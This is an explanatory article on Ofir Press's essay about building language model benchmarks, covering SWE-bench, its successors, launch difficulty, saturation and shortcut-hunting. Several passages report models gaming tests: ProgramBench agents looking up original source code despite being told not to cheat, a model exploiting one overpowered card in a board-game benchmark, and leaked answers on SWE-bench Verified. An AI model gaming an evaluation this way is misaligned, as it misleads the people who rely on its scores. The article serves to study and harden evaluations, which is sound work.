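# Ofir Press's essay on how to build good language model benchmarks

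## The essay, its author and SWE-bench

The AI researcher Ofir Press published the essay *How to Build Good Language Modeling Benchmarks* on his website in 2024. Press co-created SWE-bench, a test of how well AI models fix faults in real software, and he wrote the essay for people who want to build their own tests. He advises them to choose tasks that people really do and that are very hard for current models, and to have a program grade the answers cheaply and give a single overall score.

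A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the classic recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders compete using the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. For language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the training set is now much of the internet, so a benchmark maker often supplies only the test set.

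Researchers use benchmark scores to see whether the field is progressing. Outsiders use them to find a model worth using, as Ruder points out in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*. AI companies also have a commercial interest in the scores. According to sshh in *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, benchmark results are the highlight of every major model launch. Once a company expects to publish a score, its engineers work to raise it, so whoever chooses the tasks gets some influence over what models become good at.

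### Press's work

Press has published on neural language models since 2016. For the first six years he looked for ways to improve the models themselves without making them larger or slower. He and Lior Wolf introduced weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of word vectors for its input and output. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT both used it. ALiBi, from his doctoral years at the University of Washington, lets a model handle longer texts than those it was trained on. The last paper of his doctorate was about self-ask, a prompt that gets a model to write and answer smaller questions before it answers the main one.

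He then moved to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher and began working on benchmarks. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, with Press as one of its seven authors and Carlos Jimenez and John Yang as lead authors. SWE-agent was out by April 2024, the date SWE-bench's *Press* page gives for the first videos about it. An agent is a model plus software that lets it take actions such as opening and editing files, and SWE-agent was the first open-source agent to pass 10% on SWE-bench.

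Press then built more benchmarks, all with collaborators. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal extend the original to other programming languages and to tasks with images. In SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, the model has to make working code faster. In CodeClash, each agent maintains its own codebase over several rounds, and the codebases compete. SciCode covers scientific programming, CritPt physics research, AssistantBench errands on the web, CiteME the tracing of citations, and VideoGameBench video games. Press describes all this work as a way to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He seems to care more about giving model developers a target than about ranking current models, which helps make sense of the essay.

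### What the essay recommends

Reduced to a sentence each, the principles are these:

1. The tasks should be natural ones that people really do, and a system that solved them should be useful to somebody.
2. The tasks should be so hard that the best models fail nearly all of them when the benchmark comes out.
3. A program should be able to grade the answers, with no human judge.
4. Running the benchmark should be cheap.
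5. The result should come down to a single number.
6. The maker should look for shortcuts, ways to raise the score without gaining the ability in question, before anyone else finds them.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) give the fullest published account of the first two in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. The usefulness test, as they state it, is whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a human more productive. On difficulty, they say the launch score, the best score any model reaches when a benchmark is published, should be between 0.1% and 10%. They call a benchmark already dead if the top model starts at 80%.

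Press has rewritten the passage on difficulty several times because models improved so fast. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* quotes one version, in which he calls for benchmarks on which systems would get "-200% at launch". The passage on difficulty is also the part of the essay that people remember. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher who blogs as shash42 treats it as the standard advice for people who build benchmarks, and complains that readers overlook the warning about shortcuts, which Press put near the end under "Bonus and other guidelines".

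### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 old issues from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue describing it. Someone with a fix then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Careful contributors include tests, small programs that run the code and check that it behaves as it should. The issues in SWE-bench were resolved this way, so each comes with a known solution and tests that can check other solutions.

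To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and chose 12 repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. They collected all 93,139 pull requests from these repositories. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

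For the last filter, the team restored each candidate's project to its state just before the fix, added the new tests, and ran them. They then applied the human fix and ran the same tests again. They discarded the candidate if the project would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the human fix had newly created, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. About one pull request in forty passed every filter. The resulting 2,294 tasks are spread unevenly across projects, with 850 from Django and 11 from Flask, another web framework.

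Seven people were able to assemble more than two thousand tasks because scripts did most of this work. The manual work was building a working installation for each release of each project. The process did not include having a person read every issue to check whether it contained enough information to solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified, a later subset of 500 tasks checked by human engineers, was meant to address this omission.

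A model taking the benchmark receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase. The issue averages 195 words and includes only comments written before work on the fix began, so that later discussion cannot reveal the fix. The codebase averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The model must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and add. Most of the job is finding the right place to edit, because the median human fix changes about 15 lines in a single function.

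Grading starts from a clean copy of the project. A script adds the tests, which the model has not seen, then applies the model's patch and runs everything. Two groups of tests count:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They show whether the problem in the issue has gone away. Every task has at least one, and the median task has exactly one.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They show whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51.

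The model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply even after the script tries to repair its formatting. The patch need not resemble the human one. There is no partial credit, though in 2023 this mattered less than it might seem. Jimenez and colleagues found that most of the failed patches that applied did not make any fail-to-pass test pass.

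### One task, from issue to verdict

One task that Jimenez and colleagues examine by hand comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation for Python code. Programmers describe a function's parameters in a comment beside it, and a Sphinx extension called napoleon turns the comment into a formatted page. A user reported that napoleon did not properly format the heading "Other Parameters" when a setting named `napoleon_use_param` was on. The report was good because it quoted the code the user suspected and included an example that reproduced the fault.

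The model was SWE-Llama, a version of Meta's open CodeLlama that the team had trained on about 10,000 other GitHub fixes. They had started with 19,000 and dropped the longest. In this run, the team made the task easier by giving the model the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed. With the issue and the instructions, the input came to 1,558 lines.

SWE-Llama found the right function, but its patch made the function behave as though the setting were always on. The human programmer had copied the logic of the neighbouring function for ordinary parameters, which checks the setting before picking a layout. SWE-Llama's patch failed one of the project's tests, which builds a page with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text, so the verdict was "not resolved".

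The verdict is fair, because any reviewer who knew the project would have caught the mistake. But it depended on somebody having written a test for the case that the user did not complain about.

### The result at launch

The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. SWE-Llama resolved 0.70% and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%, or about four tasks. The team could afford to run GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the benchmark, and it resolved none of those tasks.

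Claude 2's low score was partly due to the harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs it on the tasks and collects its answers. No model of the time could read 438,000 lines, so the team used a keyword search called BM25 to choose which files to show. With the amount of text that worked best for Claude 2, the search found at least one of the files that needed changing in only about 35% of tasks. In the rest, Claude 2 saw none of them. It also had only one attempt and no way to run the code. When the team gave it the right files, it resolved 110 tasks, or 4.8%, more than twice as many as with the search. Jimenez and colleagues called their methods the simplest available and invited others to try agents.

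These numbers are now out of date. By the end of 2025, Chen could list three models that scored 78% or more on SWE-bench Verified, and Yang has since told Snorkel AI that the original set-up "was meaningful for two years".

### How far SWE-bench matches the advice

SWE-bench closely matches the essay's criterion of usefulness. Every task began as something a user wanted badly enough to report and a maintainer thought worth merging. Its launch score of 1.96% is also well within the range that El Filali and Bedar give. The team used no models to filter out solvable tasks, and the score was low because real repositories were that hard in 2023. The benchmark reports a single number, the percentage of tasks resolved, and grades solutions automatically with the projects' own tests. However, Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code. Models' patches were often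 less thorough or less readable than human ones.

SWE-bench fits the essay's advice least well on cost. Its authors could not pay for a full run of GPT-4, and they concede that evaluation can be slow and expensive. Partly for that reason, they released SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks.

They worried that a model might take a shortcut by copying a fix from memory, having seen later versions of the same projects in training. To check, they compared scores on tasks from before 2023 with scores on newer ones. Claude 2 scored 4.87% on the older tasks and 4.23% on the newer ones, and most other models showed a similarly small difference. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but it was tested on a quarter of the tasks and had so few successes that the drop is hard to interpret.

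El Filali and Bedar summarize Press as arguing that SWE-bench succeeds because it consists of real GitHub issues, and fixing bugs is a natural, daily task. Readers might infer that his other principles also came from SWE-bench's success, but he and his co-authors held two of them before the benchmark had any record to learn from. The 2023 SWE-bench paper already says that tasks must be too hard for existing models and that answers must be easy to verify.

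Following them did not bring quick success either. Yang told Latent Space, in *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, that most people ignored SWE-bench for months after its release. That changed when the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, and used SWE-bench to show what Devin could do. Two weeks before the launch, someone at Cognition had emailed Yang to say "we have a good number".

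## Choosing tasks that people really do

Cognition's score was worth advertising because programmers could see what it meant. They fix bugs every day, and an agent that fixes some of them saves them time. Press wants other benchmarks to be as easy to justify, which is the point of his usefulness test.

### Natural tasks and natural questions

The essay's bad examples, as El Filali and Bedar retell them, include benchmarks that resemble IQ tests. The model completes a pattern in a diagram or picks the answer to a logic puzzle, which people rarely do outside tests. Other benchmarks start from a sensible task and make it strange. A shop might want to know whether a customer's review is positive or negative, but a common academic exercise is to sort a sentence's sentiment into one of 19 categories, which seems to have little practical use.

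The last example is a medical question of the form "Doctor, my elbow hurts, choose option C". People do ask doctors about sore elbows, but a good doctor would ask how the pain started before offering an opinion. If developers train models to do well on multiple-choice questions like this one, the models get better at choosing from a list of answers, which real patients don't provide.

A dispute in 2026 concerned much the same flaw. A paper in *Nature Health* led to headlines that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, had underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies, and a member of OpenAI's health team objected. As Kucharski explains in *Benchmark bickering*, the researchers had used invented scenarios, made the model choose one multiple-choice answer after a single message, and prevented it from asking follow-up questions. OpenAI had an obvious interest in objecting, but the result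 is weak evidence of how the service would do in a conversation where it could ask questions.

A GitHub issue describes a problem that a user really wanted fixed, and it comes with no list of answers to choose from. A correct patch could go straight into the project.

Benchmark makers can also start from their own needs. In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini complains that existing tests resemble homework, and builds his own from the kinds of tasks he gives models. He has them start a programming project from a description, change existing code to run faster or in another language, and find facts that are hard to search for. Carlini clearly wants the answers, though his test reflects one programmer's habits.

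### Collecting real tasks in bulk

One person doesn't make enough requests to fill a benchmark of hundreds of tasks, so benchmark makers use records that people created for other reasons. In SWE-bench's case, programmers had done the laborious work of writing solutions and tests years earlier.

Most of the records turn out to be unusable. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) collected 135,000 pull requests from 17 JavaScript projects for *SWE-bench Multimodal*, a version of SWE-bench about software with a visual side. Only 1,478 both resolved an issue and had an image or video in the issue or the tests. The team could install the software and run the tests for 679 of these. They then dropped 36 whose tests gave different results on repeated runs and 24 that a human reader judged impossible, which left 619 tasks. Preparing each project to run took an average of ten hours of manual work.

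The filters also remove whole kinds of work. A change that nobody wrote a test for cannot enter the benchmark, however much users wanted it. Kabir, who built SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, rejected issues that lacked detail and issues where the programmers ended up taking a different approach from the one proposed. This is fair, since a model could not have guessed the new approach, but it excludes cases that required design decisions, which are a large part of a programmer's job. Private code is missing because outsiders cannot collect it.

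Some newer projects try to recover part of what the filters remove. In May 2026 the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch and so have to design them. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that engineers save a copy of their code and a rough specification before starting an ordinary job. An AI model would then turn the finished job into a task with grading criteria, which the engineer could check quickly while the work was still fresh in mind. This might capture vague requests, but it relies on engineers volunteering their work.

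### What SWE-bench Verified tests

This filtering left mostly bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Brand and Denain (2025) cite an Amazon classification in which 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which tidy code without changing what it does.

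Most of the fixes are small. The engineers who checked the tasks estimated how long each would take an experienced programmer who knew the project, and Yang and colleagues made similar estimates for SWE-bench Multimodal:

| Estimated time | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Average lines changed in Verified | Share of SWE-bench Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 | 13% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 | 43% |
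| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 | 38% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given | 6% |

The time estimates for Verified may be too low. When the AI evaluation organization METR had engineers complete four tasks from the shortest category, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and Brand and Denain point out that nobody recorded how well these engineers knew the code.

The tasks also come from only twelve projects. Nearly half of the tasks are from Django, and five projects account for more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably seen all of these projects in training, so they may do worse on a company's private code, which most software engineers work on.

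Some issues suggest a fix, which Aleithan and colleagues call a "solution leak" that makes the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain reply that good bug reports often suggest fixes and that many projects ask for them. By Press's standard they are right, since removing the suggestions would make the reports less natural. However, in some tasks the user has already done part of the diagnosis.

Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That ability would free engineers to work on design and new features, but it is much narrower than the name "SWE-bench" suggests, since SWE stands for software engineering. shash42 regards such narrowness as a practical compromise and would give benchmarks more modest names.

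Reiter (2025) argues in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* that programmers mostly use these models as assistants, so they care about how well a model works with a person. In SWE-bench the model works alone, and better names would not solve this problem. A benchmark can use real tasks and still not test a model the way people would use it.

### More languages, and pictures

SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal broaden SWE-bench's narrow choice of projects. Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. Kabir kept it small so that it would run quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. Its results ranged from 58% in Rust to 29% in C and C++, though these figures are rough because each language has only about 40 tasks. Kabir thinks the gap with Verified suggests that models were better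 at Python, but he had no difficulty ratings, so he couldn't rule out that Multilingual's tasks were harder. The gap has since narrowed. Wizwand's *Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.5% in February 2026, close to what leading models scored on Verified a few months earlier.

The tasks in Multilingual are no larger than before, with a median fix of ten lines. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark in the same style, has larger tasks, whose solutions average 107 lines and usually span about four files (Raykar, 2025). To make these tasks fair, its makers had people rewrite the issues to include any missing information, and added requirements based on the tests. The model therefore gets a clearer request than the original programmers had.

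Images matter more in SWE-bench Multimodal than in the original SWE-bench, where only 5.6% of tasks contained one. Human readers judged that 83.5% of the Multimodal tasks with an image in the issue could not be solved without it. For instance, a user might post a screenshot of a badly drawn map with little explanation.

Multimodal also showed how closely developers had fitted their agents to SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues tried to adapt the four best open-source systems and gave up on two. One of those two, AutoCodeRover, had tools that depended on Python and even on knowledge of the specific projects in SWE-bench. Another, Agentless, solved none of the practice tasks until the team replaced its Python-reading component. SWE-agent, the most flexible of the four, resolved 12% of the tasks, and the next best resolved 6%. SWE-bench's tasks were natural in the way Press recommends, but developers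 had still built systems that worked on little else.

### Realism and validity

SWE-bench is unusual in using real tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a small language model. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

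Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Exam-style questions and similar stand-ins appeared in 37%, and multiple choice, the format of the elbow question, appeared in 40%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their disagreement can't explain such a large shortage of real tasks.

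Press could cite these numbers in his favour, but Bean and colleagues are mainly concerned with construct validity. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Realistic tasks help with this but don't guarantee it, because a real task usually calls on several abilities and a model can fail for lack of any of them. For instance, Claude 2's score when SWE-bench launched partly measured the keyword search that chose the files it was given.

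Real tasks can also be a poor sample. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it would handle larger ones. Similarly, a model may do well on Django's old bugs because its training data included so much about Django.

Only 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity. Researchers can gather such evidence by comparing scores with an outside judgement. For example, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. METR warns that taking the scores at face value can lead people to overestimate how useful agents are, but notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

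### The case for artificial tasks

If real tasks mix abilities, a researcher interested in one ability may prefer to construct a task that isolates it. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that naturally occurring examples are appealing, but say that for some abilities no suitable examples occur. For instance, testing whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another requires pairs of related sentences, which people seldom write. Wei departs further from Press in *Successful language model evals*, observing that successful tests often measure things "central to intelligence". His examples include exam problems and mathematics.

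Epoch AI's EBR-bench, from July 2026, is a good example of an artificial test with a clear purpose. Models play the board game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row, taking notes as they go, and try to score as highly as possible in the last fifth of the games. Nobody needs a machine to do this, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) uses the game as a stand-in for learning on the job, which is hard to observe directly because a model may have already learned the job in training. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would have learned little about it in training, and one played almost entirely with cards and text so that trouble interpreting images would not explain low scores.

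GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved with practice, and all stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21. They also tried few of the available card decks, even though most of their games were for learning. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 points, so poor note-taking was not the whole problem. A more detailed guide has since helped more. An experiment this clean would be difficult to run in an office.

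The result held only until October, when Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The score matters here only as a sign of a broader ability to learn, and exploiting one card is weak evidence of that ability, even though a human who did the same would be playing well.

Artificial tests can also distinguish models that score the same on practical tests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on an index of coding tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently agents learn the rules of unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

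Press himself co-authored a test of this kind. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play ten video games, including *Doom II* and *Kirby's Dream Land*, from the screen image alone. People do play video games, but a model that finished one would not make anybody more productive. The team argues that games exercise perception, navigation and memory, which people find easy and models do not. They kept three of the games secret to discourage developers from building systems for particular titles.

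The best models completed 0.48% of VideoGameBench. Models were too slow for games that run in real time, so the team also made a Lite version that pauses while the model generates its next action. The best score on Lite was 1.6%. Lite uses a partly different set of games, but a score that low suggests slowness was not the main obstacle.

Press evidently does not treat usefulness as an absolute rule, and his opponents would not defend all the examples he calls bad. Bean and colleagues also dislike multiple choice, because models can game it and it rarely resembles real use. The two sides disagree mainly about puzzles and games, and which view is better depends on what the scores are for. A game like Earthborne Rangers is probably better for finding out why models struggle with long, unfamiliar jobs. But Press mostly builds benchmarks as targets for developers, so it matters what they gain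 by training for the test. Epoch AI thinks that focused training could plausibly raise scores on EBR-bench and that companies have not made it a priority. A company that did might only get a model that is good at one board game, whereas training for SWE-bench produces a model that can fix some bugs, even though many of the benchmark's tasks come from Django.

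## Making a benchmark hard at release and keeping it hard

A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it. Developers then can't use it as a target, and its scores no longer distinguish one model from another. Press tries to delay saturation by making benchmarks on which models score as low as possible at release.

Konwinski (2024) makes a similar case in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, comparing benchmarks to the small tests programmers write for their code. Programmers can see from a failing test what to work on next. Konwinski likes SWE-bench because the best models of the day failed most of it, and those failures direct research towards abilities the models lack.

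### Room to grow

Suppose the next generation of models triples the previous generation's scores. A benchmark that started at 30% would reach 90%, leaving little room for improvement, while one that started at 2% would reach only 6%. A second tripling would take the harder benchmark to 18%, and a third to 54%. A benchmark that started at 10%, the top of Press's recommended range, would need two triplings to reach 90%.

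In the version of the essay that Chen quotes, Press goes further and tells benchmark makers to imagine systems scoring -200%, on questions so hard that "even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero". A benchmark of this kind can't report a negative score, but a model that scores zero may be close to solving its first question or far from it, and Press wants it to be far.

This advice fits poorly with the 0.1% at the bottom of Press's range. If every model scores zero, the benchmark can't rank them, and a developer who tries ten new ideas can't tell which helped. A score of 1% or 2% leaves almost as much room for improvement and gives developers some way to compare models and ideas.

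Scores don't rise in regular threefold steps either. SWE-bench's top score rose more than sixfold in five months, from Claude 2's 1.96% in October 2023 to SWE-agent's 12.47% in March 2024 (the date given on SWE-bench's news page). The runner-up was still at about 3.8% when Konwinski looked in May. SWE-agent is a harness, so much of this increase came from giving a model better tools.

### SWE-bench from 2% to 95%

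After August 2024, developers mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. Switching to this test probably raised scores in itself, because the engineers who checked its tasks had removed many that no model could fairly be expected to solve.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
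| July 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| Late 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

Mini-SWE-agent is a harness of about 100 lines of Python, so by mid-2025 models needed little help to do well. The June 2026 score comes from Digital Applied (2026), which collected results from public leaderboards.

By late 2025, the leading models had similar scores on Verified. Chen lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Gemini 3 Flash at 78.0%. On 500 tasks, the difference between two scores of about 80% has a standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points if the models' errors are independent, so the 2.9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 is better. Chen also cites an Epoch AI finding that changing only the harness could move scores by 11%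 to 15%. He estimates that Verified was able to measure the best models for about 15 months.

The top score then rose another 14 points in about six months. Some of that gain may come from models memorizing answers, since OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark in February, citing flawed tests and leaked answers (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Yang's estimate that SWE-bench was useful for two years fits the bunching of scores in late 2025.

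### Keeping only the tasks a model fails

The quickest way to get a low launch score is to remove every task a current model can solve. SWE-bench Verified has many tasks that could be removed this way. A model that solved three quarters of the 194 tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes, and nothing else, would score 29%. Chen thinks any decent coding model should manage that, so the first 29 points only help to identify bad models.

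shash42 warns against this kind of filtering, because a model can fail a task by bad luck. Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 tasks. A model always solves 600 of them, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. The maker runs the model once. It fails the 200 impossible tasks and about 100 of the uncertain ones, and the maker publishes those 300. The launch score is 0%. But if the maker runs the same model again, it solves about half of the 100 uncertain tasks, or 50 out of 300, and its score "rises" to 17%.

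More generally, if *p* is the model's chance of solving a task, its expected score on the second run is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*, with both averages taken over the original tasks. If the model always solves or always fails each task, the second score is zero. If it has the same 70% chance on every task, the expected second score is 70%, so filtering has not made the benchmark harder. shash42 uses the 70% case as an illustration and accepts that real benchmarks fall somewhere in between, because some tasks are harder than others for current models.

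Filtering also distorts the ranking at release. Another model with the same chance of solving each task would score 17%, while the model used for filtering scored 0%. Running the model more times before filtering greatly reduces this distortion. If the maker kept only the tasks that the model failed four times in a row, about 212 would remain, and the model would score about 3% on its next run.

Extra runs don't remove broken tasks, which always remain after filtering. If 20 of 1,000 tasks were impossible because of a mistake, they would make up 2% of the full set but 7% of the 300 that remained. Chen found a likely example in Verified. The issue describes one fault, but the official fix is more than 150 lines and addresses five. As far as he could tell, none of more than 100 submitted systems had solved it.

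Some makers still select for difficulty. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote change requests for real projects, and the final 100 tasks were chosen to be hard for current frontier models. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The grader gives partial credit, so these scores look higher than they would under SWE-bench's grading, and on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. The launch score is far above Press's range, but the seven models' scores span 35 points, so the benchmark separates them well.

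### What would a high score take?

shash42's larger complaint is that a low launch score is the wrong goal. A benchmark's makers should care about how high somebody could get by trying hard to raise the score, and about what that person would have to do. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on many similar tasks until it scores 90%. What would it be able to do, and what would it still be unable to do?

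Multiple-choice tests can often be answered through shortcuts, because their makers tend to invent the wrong answers and the right one can stand out. When shash42 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer choices alone, they found that such shortcuts were common. On MMMU Pro, whose questions are supposed to require looking at an image, they could answer at least half correctly without the image.

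A more recent example is PostTrainBench, which people treat as a measure of how well AI could automate AI research. An agent gets ten hours, one powerful GPU and access to the web, and must train a small model to do better at a given task. The most promising method is to download reasoning written by a stronger model and train the small one to copy it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two leaders when shash42 wrote, did this in most of their runs. A company with the world's best model has no stronger one to copy, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent could help that company improve its own model.

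Press wants developers to spend years trying to raise their scores on a benchmark, so shortcuts matter even if current models don't use them. Some benchmark makers disagree, which is reasonable for a score reported once. But over years developers will find the shortcuts, some before others, and this makes comparisons misleading. shash42 therefore recommends attacking a benchmark before releasing it. The makers can improve the harness, train a small model on similar tasks and read its answers, or ask experts how they would cheat. shash42 once asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for shortcuts in some new data, and redesigned the evaluation because of what it found.

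Press could reply that his "Bonus and other guidelines" already give this warning. shash42 agrees, calls the guidelines ahead of their time, and sees no conflict with making benchmarks hard. Removing shortcuts also helps a benchmark stay hard for longer. The two differ mostly in what they prioritize, which matters when a small team is short of time. The team can easily advertise a low score at launch, but nobody outside it sees the shortcuts it removed.

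A launch score can also be low because the makers used a weak harness, as happened with Claude 2 on SWE-bench. shash42 argues that a benchmark isn't hard if a few extra lines of instructions can saturate it. Testing models without special instructions, as some makers say they want to do, doesn't avoid this problem, because developers can train a model to behave as though it had always received those instructions, which raises the ordinary score too.

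### ProgramBench at zero

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which Press co-wrote, comes closest to following his advice about -200%. The model receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code. It can run the program any number of times to study its behavior, then must write its own version in any programming language. Hidden tests check whether the copy gives the same results as the original. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the largest has 2.7 million lines of code.

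When the benchmark came out in May 2026, all nine models scored 0%, partly because a model gets credit for a program only if it passes every test. The median program has 770 tests, and an almost perfect copy scores the same as a useless one. The team therefore also counted the programs on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 3%, but six of the nine models still scored zero. A reader can compare those six only by the share of tests passed, which Yang and colleagues warn is an unreliable guide to how much of a program works.

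Some models also used little of the 1,000 steps and six hours they were allowed per program. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 model calls, which cost $0.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet with only 93 calls, so longer runs did not guarantee success. Still, GPT-5.4 may have scored zero partly because it tended to stop early, which a different prompt might have changed.

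The top score stayed at zero for about a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two of its higher reasoning settings, using C at one and Python at the other. The task was to write cmatrix, a program that draws an animation in a terminal and is one of the easiest in the set. Solving one task out of 200 gives a score of 0.5%, which put the benchmark inside Press's range. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to eighteen months, though he expected the hardest programs to take longer.

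The ProgramBench team looked for shortcuts before releasing the benchmark. In one experiment, they gave models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the team could not rely on them to catch cheating. Instead, the team cut off internet access and let models run the program file but not read its contents. This makes the work less natural, since programmers use the internet all the time, but it makes a rise in the score easier to trust.

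shash42's question about a 90% score still has an awkward answer here. Such a model would be very good at copying a program's behaviour, but its code might be hard for anyone to maintain. Models in the experiment liked to put everything in one large file. Yang admits that even at 80%, people could reasonably ask for more than this.

Yang also told Snorkel AI about a diagram in which Press divides benchmarks into five levels. The first three contain tasks that people can do. Yang places ProgramBench in the fourth because, he says, although people wrote the programs in it, nobody could rebuild FFmpeg alone in a month. The fifth consists of problems that nobody has solved. In looking for harder tasks, Press has thus moved beyond the everyday work that made SWE-bench easy to justify.

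### SWE-sweep and missing bug reports

SWE-sweep stays closer to that work, but makes bug fixing harder by removing the bug report. According to *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article from October, researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere collected 4,100 past bugs from 100 open-source projects. For each project, they chose a version of the code that contained many of the bugs at once. The model has to find and fix the bugs without hints. The team kept only bugs that a careful reader could discover from the code, for instance where a function doesn't do what its comment describes.

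GPT-6 Astra fixed 9.5% of the bugs, at an average cost of $32.50 per project. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 4.7% and cost more than twice as much. Kimi K3, in ninth place, fixed 0.6%. With 4,100 bugs, even 0.6% is about 25 fixes, so the benchmark can separate weak models as well as strong ones. A poor harness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers used mini-SWE-agent and found no clear advantage in switching to commercial harnesses such as Claude Code or Codex.

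The scoring rule may explain more. A model gets zero for the whole project if it breaks something that used to work, which is strict but sensible, since an automatic inspector shouldn't damage working software. It also gets no credit for fixing a real bug that isn't on the list. The score therefore partly measures whether the model finds the same bugs that people happened to find, and a model could do a lot of useful work and still score badly.

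### Which benchmarks last?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for features that help benchmarks last. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers, added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, and narrowed the set to 60 that used only text and had usable leaderboards. Twenty-three researchers recorded the age, size, format and other properties of each benchmark.

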